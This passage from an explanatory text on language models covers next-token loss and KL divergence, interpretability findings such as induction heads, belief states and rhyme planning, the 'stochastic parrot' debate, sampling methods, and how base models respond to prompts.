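Even a perfect model would have some loss, because text is partly unpredictable. Suppose that, across all text of the kind the model trains on, the chicken context continues with "tired" 60% of the time, "wide" 30% and "blue" 10%. Call this distribution P and the model's distribution Q. The expected loss splits into two parts:

−Σ P(w) log Q(w) = −Σ P(w) log P(w) + Σ P(w) log [P(w) / Q(w)]

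where Σ means adding up over all tokens w. The first term on the right is the entropy of P, which measures how unpredictable the text is. No model can reduce it. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from P to Q, the extra loss that comes from using Q instead of P. It is never negative, and it is zero only when Q equals P.

| Model's probabilities for "tired", "wide", "blue" | Entropy | KL divergence | Expected loss |
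|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| 0.84, 0.11, 0.04 | 0.90 | 0.17 | 1.07 |
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 1.85 |

All three models rank "tired" first, but the one that is nearly certain of it has about twice the loss of the ideal model, because the objective rewards getting the whole distribution right. This holds for every context, so the ideal model would reproduce the conditional distribution of the text, giving each token the probability with which it actually follows the context.

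The loss penalizes a model much more for giving too little probability to a token that occurs than for giving some to tokens that don't. A model that puts 4% of its probability on tokens that never occur in a context, and divides the rest correctly, adds only 0.04 to its expected loss there. But if it gives a probability of 0.0001 to a token that does come next, the loss at that position is 9.2. Training therefore pushes a model to leave some probability for anything that might plausibly appear. Probability on text that never occurs still carries a penalty, though often a small one, because it has to come from text that does occur. Aboulalaâ's statement that there is "zero penalty" for it is therefore slightly too strong.

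### Why real models fall short of the ideal

Training text is a finite sample, and a model that fits it perfectly can predict new text poorly. A trigram model built from raw counts has the lowest loss any trigram model can reach on its training corpus, but its loss is infinite on new text that contains a sequence missing from that corpus, such as "saw the cat". A transformer usually does better on new text because it uses the same weights for every context, but it can also start to memorise a small corpus if it trains on it many times.

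The network also has a limited size, and gradient descent may not find the best weights for it. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (Kong, Dexheimer and Schmidt-Hieber, 2026) separates some of these sources of error mathematically. It assumes that all documents share basic linguistic patterns, but that each also has a hidden context. For example, if some friends have gone to a bar, "beer" is more likely than "three course menu" to follow "ordered a". The paper derives an upper limit on the KL divergence for a transformer that predicts such text.

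The limit is a sum of several terms. One falls as the number of training documents grows, but is larger for bigger networks, which need more data to set their weights. Another falls as the feed-forward layers get wider. A third falls as the document gets longer, because more text gives the model more evidence about the hidden context. So more data alone won't remove the error if the network is too small, and neither more data nor a bigger network will help much if the context is too short to show what the document is about. The result applies to a simplified kind of text and assumes that training finds the best available weights.

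*Stability as a Liability* (2026) notes that minimising the loss does not directly constrain the model outside its training text. The network still produces a distribution for a context in an invented language or a random string of symbols, but that distribution may be good or bad, depending on how the learned weights happen to generalise to the new input.

Even the ideal model would reproduce what people write, including their mistakes. Suppose "The capital of Australia is" is followed by "Canberra" in 80% of its occurrences in the training text and by "Sydney" in 20%. The ideal model would give "Sydney" a probability of 0.2 in that context, and lowering it would increase the loss. The loss measures only how well the model predicts the text. As Aboulalaâ puts it, "no term in its objective refers to the world". Accuracy still helps to predict text when people usually write true things, so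 a context that resembles an encyclopaedia should make "Canberra" more likely.

### What a forward pass does not contain

Unlike infini-gram, a standard transformer does not search its training text, or any other database, during a forward pass. Anything it retains from that text is in its weights, which it uses in the same sequence of multiplications and additions whether the context is a history question or a poem. COUNT is an exception because it has a table of n-gram counts.

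The architecture also has no separate place to store a goal. The training program calculates the loss outside the forward pass and stops running when training ends. Researchers have to study the trained network to find out whether its weights contain patterns that work like plans or goals.

The network also keeps no record of earlier conversations. Jurafsky and Martin stress that a prompt changes the context and the activations, the temporary numbers inside the network, but not the weights. Two users who supply exactly the same context get the same distribution, apart from tiny rounding differences, regardless of what either asked the day before. The context also has a maximum length, and tokens beyond it have no effect. A product can "remember" a user without retraining the model only if its software saves information and puts it into a later context.

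### Current variants

Multi-token prediction changes the training objective by adding output layers, called heads, that predict tokens further ahead while the main head still predicts the next one. Gloeckle and colleagues introduced the method with independent heads, according to *Efficient Pre-Training with Token Superposition* (2026). The Chinese company DeepSeek used a modified version, in which the predictions build on one another, for its DeepSeek-V3 model. In *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (2026), the total loss is the usual next-token loss plus the extra heads' losses, weighted by a constant. Developers can include the extra heads in pre-training or, as *On the Information Loss of Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) describes, add them to a finished model and train them afterwards.

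The extra heads can also speed up generation. Suppose "She flew to" is equally likely to continue with "New York" or "Los Angeles". Heads that predict the two tokens independently could propose "New Angeles". The main model then checks the proposal in one forward pass, which produces a distribution at every position. It can accept "New" and reject "Angeles", which is very unlikely after "New". *AdaMTP* (2026) notes that this procedure preserves the model's original output distribution. The main head therefore still works as described above, although pre-training with extra heads leads to different weights.

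Looped transformers run the same blocks several times, so they can do more computation without storing more weights. Some designs can repeat the blocks more times for harder inputs. The embeddings, attention formula, logits and softmax stay the same, and developers can train these networks with the usual next-token loss.

Diffusion language models differ more from the process described above. Diffusion began as a way to generate images. Developers gradually add noise to an image and train a network to reverse the process. A common version for text replaces a random share of the tokens with a mask symbol instead, and trains the network to predict the missing tokens from the text on both sides. To generate text, the model starts with a row of masks and fills them in over several steps, often many tokens at a time.

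Diffusion language models usually still have embeddings, attention, feed-forward layers and a softmax over the vocabulary, but they don't use a causal mask or generate strictly from left to right. One forward pass predicts tokens at many positions. Calculating the exact probability of a whole text is usually impractical, so researchers often report a bound on the log-perplexity. Cross-entropy still splits into entropy and KL divergence, and *Beyond Surface Reasoning* (2025) uses this split to show that the ideal model matches the data's conditional distribution when predicting any later part of a text from an earlier one.

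## What the network learns in order to predict

Pre-training determines the loss but not the calculations a network uses to reduce it. A transformer could, for instance, become a compressed n-gram model, with its weights in place of a table of counts. Transformers' predictions resemble those of n-gram models, especially early in training, but researchers have also found calculations inside trained networks that go beyond looking up counts from the training text.

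### How closely the predictions follow counts

In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) measured the resemblance in 1,418 snapshots of base models at different points in pre-training. The models had between 14 million and 12 billion parameters and included two kinds of neural network besides transformers. They took about 78,000 words from web sentences that were not in any of the models' training data, and recorded the log-probability each model gave each word. They then tried to predict these log-probabilities from three simple measures: the word's overall frequency, its 5-gram probability (both from infini-gram counts) and its similarity in meaning to the words before it.

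At the best point in each model's training, the three measures together explained 86% to 98% of the variance in its log-probabilities. But that point comes very early, when the model has learned little except which words are common. A network with random weights gives every token roughly the same probability, so it can greatly reduce its loss by making words like "the" more probable and words like "hippopotamus" less probable, whatever the context. If a model had learned only this, word frequency alone would explain 100% of the variance. The 98% figure therefore mostly reflects how little the model uses context at that stage.

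As training continues, frequency matters less and 5-gram probability matters more, and the three measures together explain much less of the variance. The drop is largest in the biggest models, which also start to outperform small ones on standard tests around this time. Michaelov and colleagues think the biggest models have learned more complex cues. But the three measures still explain at least half the variance in every model after the first few steps of training. The models also keep giving common words more probability than 5-gram counts would predict, which can cause errors when the right answer is an unlikely word.

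Half the variance is a lot for three simple measures to explain, but it doesn't show that the network calculates 5-gram probabilities. Any good predictor will often match 5-gram counts, because the counts reflect patterns in the text. For example, "the" often follows "at the end of", so a good model will give it a high probability whether or not it calculates 5-gram probabilities.

*Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024) tests more flexible rules. Each rule uses up to seven tokens of context and can keep a token, drop it or treat it as a blank that any token can fill. For "the tired dog", one rule counts what followed exactly those words in the training text, and another counts what followed "the", any word, and then "dog". On new children's stories, the best rule's top choice matched that of a 160-million-parameter transformer 79% of the time. On Wikipedia, with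 a larger model, they matched 68% of the time.

However, Nguyen chose the best of 378 rules separately for each token, after seeing the transformer's output. With that many rules, one could match by chance. A single rule fixed in advance, which backed off from seven tokens to shorter contexts, matched the transformer only 56.7% of the time on the stories. Nguyen therefore calls the rules a description of the predictions, not an explanation. They don't show how the network would pick the right rule, which may be most of the computation.

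Transformers can in principle represent any n-gram model exactly, but they sometimes learn one less well than count-based methods do. *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?* (2024) reports this result for text generated by an n-gram model with arbitrary probabilities. In such text, knowing what follows one context doesn't help predict what follows another, so using the same weights for both has no benefit.

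### Why learning comes in stages

Michaelov and colleagues found that every model learned single-word frequencies first, then pairs, then longer sequences. A small example shows why training might pause at each stage. Suppose "mat" always follows "on the", "dog" always follows "saw the", and the two contexts are equally common. A network that uses only the last token gives "mat" and "dog" a probability of 0.5 each in both contexts. After "on the", the gradient for the "mat" logit is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so training pushes the logit up. After "saw the", the gradient is 0.5, which pushes it down by the same amount. As long as the network responds identically to the two contexts, the average gradient is zero, even though both predictions are poor.

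Varre, Yüce and Flammarion proved a general version of this for a simplified two-layer transformer in *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (2025). Each sequence in their task came from a different n-gram model, so the network had to work out the probabilities from the context. They showed that the gradient almost vanishes at solutions that use too few tokens. In an experiment with 4-gram sequences, the loss stayed flat for long periods at about the levels that shorter n-grams would reach, then dropped suddenly. The proof requires very long sequences and very large weights, so the result is a likely but unproven explanation for the stages in real language models.

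### Induction heads copy patterns from the context

An n-gram model's counts don't change while it reads. If a story introduces a "blicket" that sneezes, and the word never occurred in the training text, the model has no basis for predicting "sneezed" the next time "the blicket" appears. A transformer can make this prediction with two attention heads in different layers:

1. A head in an earlier layer copies information about each token to the position after it. The vector at "sneezed" now records that the previous token was "blicket".
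2. At the second "blicket", a head in a later layer looks for positions whose previous token was "blicket". It finds "sneezed" and raises the logit for that token.

The second head, called an induction head, works for any pair of tokens, including random ones, because the weights contain the procedure rather than particular pairs.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, used snapshots from pre-training to study how these heads develop in 34 transformer base models. They measured how much a model benefits from extra text by subtracting its loss at the 500th token of a context from its loss at the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this difference rose abruptly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, and induction heads appeared in the same period. One-layer models, which can't combine two heads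 in sequence, showed no such rise and developed no induction heads.

The researchers changed the attention formula so that each key could include information about the previous token, which lets a single layer form induction heads. One-layer models with this change learned to benefit from longer contexts, and deeper models learned to do so earlier than usual. The researchers also removed individual heads from trained models and found that in small models with attention but no feed-forward layers, almost all the benefit of a longer context came from induction heads.

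The evidence for large models is weaker, because Olsson and colleagues didn't remove heads from their full-scale models. Something else that developed at the same time could have caused part of the improvement. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) extended the experiments to somewhat bigger networks. Removing the induction heads from models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters reduced their accuracy on an artificial sequence task to chance. A 3-billion-parameter model became much less accurate but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) found that in a minimal version of the task, the training time before an induction head appears grows with the square of the context length.

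Literal copying is still close to counting, since a program could do the same by adding counts from the current document to its table. But some induction heads also match text that is only similar. In a 13-billion-parameter model, Olsson and colleagues found one that followed a sentence through its English, French and German versions, despite the different word order. Another handled lines such as "June grape: 1" and "purple frog: 2", where the number depended on whether the line paired a month or a colour with a fruit or an animal. It put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right type, even when the words were different, whereas an n-gram table can't match lines this way because its entries are for specific words, not categories such as months and fruits.

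### Tracking what the text doesn't state

Good prediction can also depend on something that never appears in the text. Researchers study this with hidden Markov models, simple generators that move between states a reader can't see and produce a token at each move. Take a generator that repeats three steps forever: produce 0, produce 1, then produce 0 or 1 at random. Call its states "zero", "one" and "random", after the step that comes next. A reader who starts in the middle doesn't know the state, but can assign it probabilities, called a belief state, and update them after each token x:

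new b(j) = Σᵢ b(i) × P(x, j | i) / P(x)

Here b(i) is the current probability of state i, P(x, j | i) is the probability that the generator produces x and moves from state i to state j, and P(x) is the total probability of x given the current belief.

If the reader starts with 1/3 for each state and sees a 1, the generator must have been in "one", which always produces 1, or "random", which does so half the time. "One" was therefore twice as likely. The generator then moved from "one" to "random" or from "random" to "zero", so the reader's new belief is 2/3 for "random" and 1/3 for "zero".

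| Tokens seen | "zero" | "one" | "random" | Probability that the next token is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

The last two rows give the same prediction for the next token but different predictions for the one after it. That later token is certain to be 0 after "0, 1" but has only a 1/4 probability of being 0 after "1, 0". A predictor that kept only its next-token probabilities would lose this difference and do worse one step later.

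Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, tested whether transformers keep such information. They trained small transformers from scratch on sequences from two hidden Markov models that no n-gram model with a fixed n can predict perfectly. They then fit a linear regression to predict the correct belief state from the residual stream. For one of the hidden Markov models, the possible beliefs form a fractal when plotted, and the regression recovered the same fractal from the network's vectors. The pattern collapsed when they shuffled the beliefs so that they no longer matched the contexts.

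The second generator had many belief states that differ but give the same next-token probabilities, like the last two rows of the table. The distances between the network's vectors matched the distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) much better than those between next-token probabilities (R² = 0.31). So training on the next token alone had led the network to store information about later tokens. These networks had no post-training, but they were toy models with a vocabulary of two or three tokens. Shai and colleagues showed that the information was there, but they didn't intervene on the networks to test whether they used it.

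In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) added the intervention and tested real language models. They gave six open models, including Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models, most of them newly designed and so unlikely to be in the training data. Regression recovered the belief states with R² values of 0.83 to 0.99. The researchers then changed the vectors at the last ten positions to match a different belief, and the models' predictions shifted towards those implied by the new belief. Inserting a random belief didn't have this effect.

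There are two reasons for caution. First, the models' predictions were usually only about as accurate as those of a predictor that used just the last few letters, even though the vectors contained more information than that. Second, a belief state determines the next-token probabilities, so the intervention may have worked by changing those probabilities directly.

Evidence from more ordinary text is weaker. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) had a language model write 400,000 short documents while a hidden variable with eight states slightly altered the model's vectors at every token. The variable usually stayed in the same state for about 20 tokens, then moved to one of two neighbouring states on a ring. A 110-million-parameter transformer trained from scratch on these documents partly tracked the variable, with an R² of 0.49. But a control model, trained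 on text in which the variable jumped between states in no particular order, reached 0.41 on the same documents. So most of the tracking came from recognising each state's influence on the text, and only a small part from learning how the states followed one another. Jerpelea didn't test whether changing the tracked information changed the predictions.

### Planning a rhyme

A rhyming couplet is a good test of whether a model prepares for words it has not yet written. The model could choose a rhyme only when it reaches the end of the second line, or it could choose the rhyme first and write the line to lead to it.

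Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, examined this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a post-trained production model from Anthropic. They trained a second network to approximate parts of the model using units called features, many of which respond to a recognisable concept. Given a first line that ended in "grab it", the model wrote the second line "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line.

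The researchers then changed these features in the original model. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that led up to "habit". When they inserted "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems, the model ended the new line with that word 70% of the time, often restructuring the whole line. For the "rabbit" couplet, changing the features had an effect only at the line break.

This is strong evidence of planning in some poems, but the researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. The model may not always plan, or the method may miss some plans. Claude 3.5 Haiku is also not a base model, so the experiment can't show whether pre-training alone would have produced the planning.

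Studies of other models had mixed results. *What's the plan?* (2026) separates forward planning, in which the model represents the coming rhyme in advance, from backward planning, in which the earlier words of the line lead up to it. It reports evidence of planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), changing the rhyme features of Qwen-3 models with 8 to 14 billion parameters changed the rhyme they produced. But when the researchers removed the change and kept the words leading up to the new rhyme, the models usually went back to the original rhyme. The earlier words had done little to prepare for the new rhyme, so backward planning was weak.

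In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) could read the coming rhyme from the vector at the line break in the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models they tested. When they replaced that vector with one from a couplet with a different rhyme, only Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme, in up to 63% of attempts. The other models, with up to 70 billion parameters, responded only when the researchers replaced the vector at the last word of the first line. These models seem to get the rhyme directly from that word when they reach the end of the second line, which doesn't require a plan. So finding a future word in a network's vectors is poor evidence that the network uses it to plan.

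### "It only predicts the next word"

These findings bear on a common argument that language models can't understand or reason. Written out in full, it goes like this:

1. Pre-training rewards a model only for predicting the next token.
2. A system trained in this way learns only which words tend to follow which.
3. Understanding requires a connection between words and what they are about, and reasoning requires steps of inference. Knowing which words tend to follow which provides neither.
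4. So a language model can neither understand nor reason.

The first premise is true of base models but not quite true of chat assistants, whose later training also rewards replies that people prefer and answers that pass a check.

The best-known defence of the third premise, at least for understanding, is a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). Two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and at first knows no English, but it is very good at finding patterns and eventually learns to predict how one of the speakers will reply. It then cuts the cable and takes that speaker's place.

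The deception may work for small talk. If the other speaker describes a new coconut catapult, the octopus can send the sort of praise that usually followed such messages. But if she asks how to escape a bear that is chasing her when she has only some sticks, the octopus can't work out an answer, because it doesn't know what bears and sticks are.

Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate with them, which usually concerns something outside language. The octopus has only the expressions. They argue that it can't learn the relation, however good a learner it is and however many messages it sees, because nothing in the messages shows what the words refer to.

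A year later, Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues applied a similar argument to large language models in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. They describe a stochastic parrot as producing text by "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, without reference to meaning. Their strongest point is that people make sense of language by imagining what the speaker had in mind, and do this automatically, even when there is no speaker. Fluent text will therefore seem meaningful whether or not the system that produced it understands anything, so fluency is not evidence of understanding.

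The main reply to the second premise is that an objective doesn't determine the method a system uses to meet it. A network that memorised an answer and one that worked it out get the same loss if they give it the same probability. But on new text that memorised answers don't cover, a network that can work things out will do better.

Lindsey and colleagues found both methods in a single prediction. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Part of the calculation goes directly from Dallas to Austin, as a memorised association would. Another part first activates features for Texas and then combines them with features for "capital". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". The intermediate step therefore affected the answer, as it would in a two-step inference.

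The same model adds 36 and 59 by estimating the total in one set of features and working out the last digit in another. The features for adding a 6 and a 9 are also active in ordinary documents where no one has asked for a sum. In one table of astronomical measurements, they helped predict that a period of about 39 minutes, starting at minute 6, would end at minute 45. Text contains many numbers that someone calculated, and a network that can do the calculation will predict them better.

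The choice between "a" and "an" can depend on a later word. In a comment on the LessWrong discussion *tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, one of the researchers gives the example of a model answering "An astronomer" when asked what to call someone who studies the stars. To give "An" a high probability, the model must already have information about the word that follows.

The second premise is therefore false if it means that a network learns only surface patterns like n-gram counts. If it means that a network learns whatever helps to predict text, the premise is true but doesn't support the conclusion, because steps of inference can help to predict text. So the argument fails for reasoning, at least if reasoning means reaching an answer through intermediate steps that affect the answer.

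### What the reply leaves open about meaning

Understanding is harder to settle, because the reply shows only that training on prediction doesn't rule it out, not that any model has it. Each experiment also shows something narrower than understanding. Shai and colleagues could tell what their networks' vectors represented because they had built the generator. Its states don't refer to anything beyond the sequence, so the network could track them perfectly without connecting symbols to the world. The "rabbit" features are closer to ordinary meaning, since they affect rhyme, grammar and the content of the line. But they connect the word to other words and concepts in the model, and Bender and Koller's question is whether any of these connect to actual rabbits.

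The answer depends partly on what meaning is. If a word's meaning consists of its role in inference and its relations to other words, the Texas and "rabbit" experiments are evidence that the model has some of it. If meaning requires contact with the things themselves or an intention to communicate, these experiments didn't test for it.

The bear example is now less convincing than the argument behind it. A current chat assistant will give sensible advice about a bear and some sticks because its training text contains a lot about both, while the octopus had only two people's messages. Bender and Koller could accept this and still say that the advice has meaning only for its reader. They also limit their claim to systems that learn from text alone, and allow that a system could learn some meaning from data that connects language to something else. Many current models train on images as well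 as text, so the original argument doesn't fully apply to them.

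## How a base model produces text and responds to a question

A forward pass produces only a next-token distribution, so other software has to turn the model's output into text. That software runs a generation loop in which it picks a token, adds it to the context and runs the model again. The loop stops when it reaches the end marker, a length limit or a string the user chose as a stopping point.

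The model computes a probability distribution over possible next tokens, and the software running it applies a rule to pick one. Anyone who runs the model can change that rule without changing the weights.

### Greedy choice, temperature and nucleus sampling

Greedy choice always takes the most probable token. In the chicken example, where "tired", "wide" and "blue" had logits of 3, 1 and 0, it picks "tired" every time. Apart from rare rounding effects, the same context always produces the same text. However, this is not necessarily the most probable text. Suppose that after "She moved to", "the" has a probability of 0.5 and "New" has 0.3. Greedy choice takes "the", and if the most probable token after that has a probability of only 0.2, the resulting pair has a probability of 0.10. If "York" has a probability of 0.8 after "New", the pair "New York" has a higher probability, 0.24.

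Sampling picks tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities. A setting known as the temperature, T, makes the choice more or less random by dividing every logit by T before the softmax:

P(w) = exp(z_w / T) / Σ exp(z_v / T)

where z_w is the logit of token w and the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary.

| Rule | "tired" | "wide" | "blue" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling at temperature 2 | 0.63 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
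| Sampling at temperature 1 | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Sampling at temperature 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| Nucleus sampling, p = 0.9, temperature 1 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Greedy choice | 1 | 0 | 0 |

At temperature 1, "tired" is 7.4 times as probable as "wide". Temperature 2 reduces this ratio to its square root, 2.7, and temperature 0.5 squares it, giving 55. Temperature never changes the ranking of the tokens. Software usually treats a temperature of 0 as greedy choice.

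Nucleus sampling, which Ari Holtzman and colleagues introduced in 2019, excludes the many unlikely tokens at the bottom of the ranking. Training pushes a model to give each of them a little probability. If the unsuitable ones add up to 1% at every step, plain sampling will pick at least one of them in 63% of 100-token texts, and the model will generate the rest of the text with that mistake in its context. Nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, discards the others, and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. With p = 0.9, "tired" falls short at 0.84, so the set also includes "wide", but not "blue". The set is larger when many tokens are plausible than when one dominates.

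QSTN's *Guide*, the documentation for a program that runs surveys on language models, includes an example that shows the difference between a distribution and a choice. The survey asked Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a base model from Alibaba, what "you" would most enjoy doing on a quiet afternoon. When the software allowed only the four option letters, the model assigned probabilities of 0.658 to reading a book, 0.227 to taking a walk, 0.061 to listening to music and 0.054 to cooking a meal. Greedy choice would return the book every time, while sampling at temperature 1 would return the walk nearly a quarter of the time. Two different answers therefore don't show that the model has changed.

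At low temperatures, a model can get stuck repeating itself. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, had models continue texts by human writers. They had to leave out some models at temperature 0 in Czech because these repeated a single sentence or paragraph indefinitely. Induction heads may be part of the reason. Once a sentence has appeared twice, copying makes a third appearance more probable, and greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. GPT-3 did poorly at high temperatures, so when Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) printed samples in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, they used a temperature of 0.7 for GPT-3 and 1 for a version trained to follow instructions.

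### A question with nothing around it

If the context is just "What is the capital of France?", a base model may answer "Paris", but it may also continue with another quiz question, a list of options like the one Llama-3.2-1B produced for Germany, or the rest of a web page. The first token or two can determine which of these appears, because each generated token becomes part of the context for the next. After "A.", for instance, a list of options is far more probable than a plain answer.

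University of New Mexico's *How language models are trained* (2026) shows how Ministral-3-8B-Base, an 8-billion-parameter model from Mistral, responded to the prompt "List three causes of World War I." The model continued it as a page from a homework-help site, with user names, timestamps from November 2013 and a heading for answers, but no causes. The temperature was only 0.1, so the output was close to what the model would produce by choosing its most likely token at each step.

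*Base Model vs. Instruction-Tuned Model*, a demonstration notebook, gives the question "What should I do on my upcoming trip to Paris?" to the two versions of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a half-billion-parameter model. The temperature is 0.7 and the output is limited to 150 tokens. The base model's text begins with a request for more specific information, as a forum member might reply, followed by a request for tips, as if the traveller were speaking again. The next paragraph starts with "I'm sorry, but as an AI language model" and continues into a numbered list of general advice, which the length limit cuts off during the third item. The instruction-tuned version starts with "Great question!", recommends the Eiffel Tower, the Louvre, Notre-Dame, Le Marais and (twice) Montmartre, and stops.

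The comparison is slightly unfair because the instruction-tuned version also received an instruction to help travellers and a short exchange of greetings. The base model's apology probably comes from chatbot text in its training data. Milička and colleagues say they can't rule out such text in the training data of recent base models such as Llama. They included OpenAI's older davinci-002 because it was less likely to have trained on chatbot text, and compared it to steel made before atomic testing. A recent base model can therefore sound like an assistant for a paragraph without any post-training.

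In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions on a varied set of instructions. The base model beat the tuned one only 2.4% of the time for Llama-2-7B and 4.7% of the time for OLMo-7B. The base models mostly produced more questions or formatting, and they rarely stopped early enough.

Hewitt and colleagues then left the weights of Llama-2-7B alone and added three simple rules to the scores from which the software chooses:

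- Raise the end marker's score steadily, until it is 15 higher after 250 tokens.
- Lower the scores of a few tokens throughout, including "I", "should" and the bracket that opens a formatting marker.
- Subtract 1.5 from the score of every token that the response has already used.

Increasing the end marker's logit by 15 makes it about three million times more probable relative to other tokens. With these rules, the model won only about 24% of comparisons, but much of a base model's apparent inability to respond is a failure to stop or to avoid repetition.

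### The same question in a transcript

People who use base models usually get an answer by changing the context. For example, the context can begin with a line saying that a conversation between a person and a knowledgeable assistant follows, then give the question after the label "Human:" and end with the label "Assistant:". In documents like this, the text after "Assistant:" is nearly always a reply, and a knowledgeable assistant's reply would be correct, so "Paris" becomes much more probable than another quiz question.

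But a transcript usually continues after one reply, often with another "Human:" label, so unless the software stops there, the loop goes on to write the user's next question and an answer to it. The model predicts both speakers' words in the same way. In *What is the Base Model Simulation of Human AI-Assistant Conversation?*, the base version of DeepSeek-V3.1 received a single line introducing a conversation between a human and Claude-5, GPT-5 or Grok-5. It then wrote both sides of 50 conversations for each assistant, each up to 2,000 tokens long. The model's training data ended before GPT-5 was released, so the data could contain only speculation about GPT-5.

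Chat products prevent such extra turns with special markers, which models learn to use in post-training. The format can still affect a model's output after post-training. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) gave Anthropic's post-trained model Claude Opus 4.6 the sentence "Please write me a poem about cats" without chat formatting. The model continued with the closing lines of a Jupyter notebook file, a document that combines text and code.

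A short cue at the end of a prompt can be enough to make a base model answer a question. When QSTN ended its survey prompt with the list of options, Qwen3-0.6B-Base added a rule about answering in percentages. When the prompt ended with "Answer: (", the model produced "A". The output ended there because the software was set to stop at the closing bracket.

### Prompting as conditioning

All these prompts leave the weights unchanged. They work by conditioning: the model gives the probability of the next token given the context, and a different context gives different probabilities. A small calculation shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose the question about France appears in three kinds of document, and the context now also contains three earlier questions, each followed by its answer. By Bayes' rule,

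P(kind | examples) ∝ P(kind) × P(examples | kind)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The figures in the first two columns are invented.

| Kind of document | Share before the examples | Chance that it contains such examples | Share after the examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions without answers | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| Questions with answers | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.984 |
| Other web pages | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.013 |

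Three examples raise the share of documents with answers from 30% to 98%, so an ideal predictor would nearly always give an answer. A real network does not have to calculate this explicitly, although the belief-state experiments suggest that models track something similar for simple generators.

This is the idea behind few-shot prompting, which OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, made famous in 2020. In one of its tests, the model had to predict the last word of a passage. GPT-3 got 76% right without examples and 86% when the prompt first showed several passages with the final word left blank and then filled in. Without the examples, nothing in the context indicates that the answer must be one word that ends the passage, so many other continuations are reasonable.

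A year later, Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic used the same method to get an assistant from a base model. As Marks and colleagues describe it, the prompt placed the user's request after fourteen conversations in which the assistant was helpful. In 2023, Bill Yuchen Lin and colleagues introduced URIAL, a much shorter prompt with a set of instructions and as few as three fixed examples. They also compared base and post-trained models token by token. According to Hewitt and colleagues, about 78% of the tokens that a post-trained model chose greedily were also the base model's first choice, and about 92% were among its top three. This suggests that a prompt has relatively little to change, but 22% of a 200-token reply is 44 tokens, and a few of them can decide whether the reply answers the question at all. The tokens to change may also be hard to identify. Hewitt and colleagues compare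 this to chess, where a strong program might agree with a weak one on 95% of moves, but working out which 5% to change, and how, might still be difficult.

A well-prompted base model can recall facts better than its post-trained version. *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall* (2026) compared the two versions of one model, giving the base model text to complete and asking the post-trained version questions in a chat. The post-trained version had a detailed prompt with examples and was also tested with yes-or-no questions. The base model scored 0.116 higher overall and did better on every type of fact. So a base model that responds to a question with a quiz may well have the answer in its weights. But a prompt can't guarantee the correct answer, because the model still gives other continuations some probability, and the fact may be missing from both its weights and the context.

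### How a chat seems to have a memory

If a user asks for the capital of France, gets "Paris" and then asks "How many people live there?", the model can connect "there" to Paris because the software sends it the whole transcript, not just the latest question. The notebook with the Paris trip prints such an input, in which the instruction, the greeting, the reply to it and the new question form one continuous string. The attention heads then process "Paris" like any other token in the context.

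If the software deletes the first exchange, nothing in the remaining text identifies the city the user means. If it replaces "Paris" with "Lyon", the model will probably give the population of Lyon, even though it never generated "Lyon" as an answer. The text is the only record of the conversation, and the model can't check whether it generated a particular line.

In practice, software avoids repeating most of the work by storing the keys and values from earlier positions, which is called caching. This works because the causal mask stops later tokens from affecting earlier positions, so the keys and values for "Paris" stay the same however the chat continues. To write a 200-token reply to a 1,000-token transcript without a cache, the network processes 1,000 positions for the first new token, 1,001 for the second and so on, for a total of 219,900, compared with 1,199 with a cache. Each new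 token still has to attend to all the earlier ones, so long chats require more computation than short ones.

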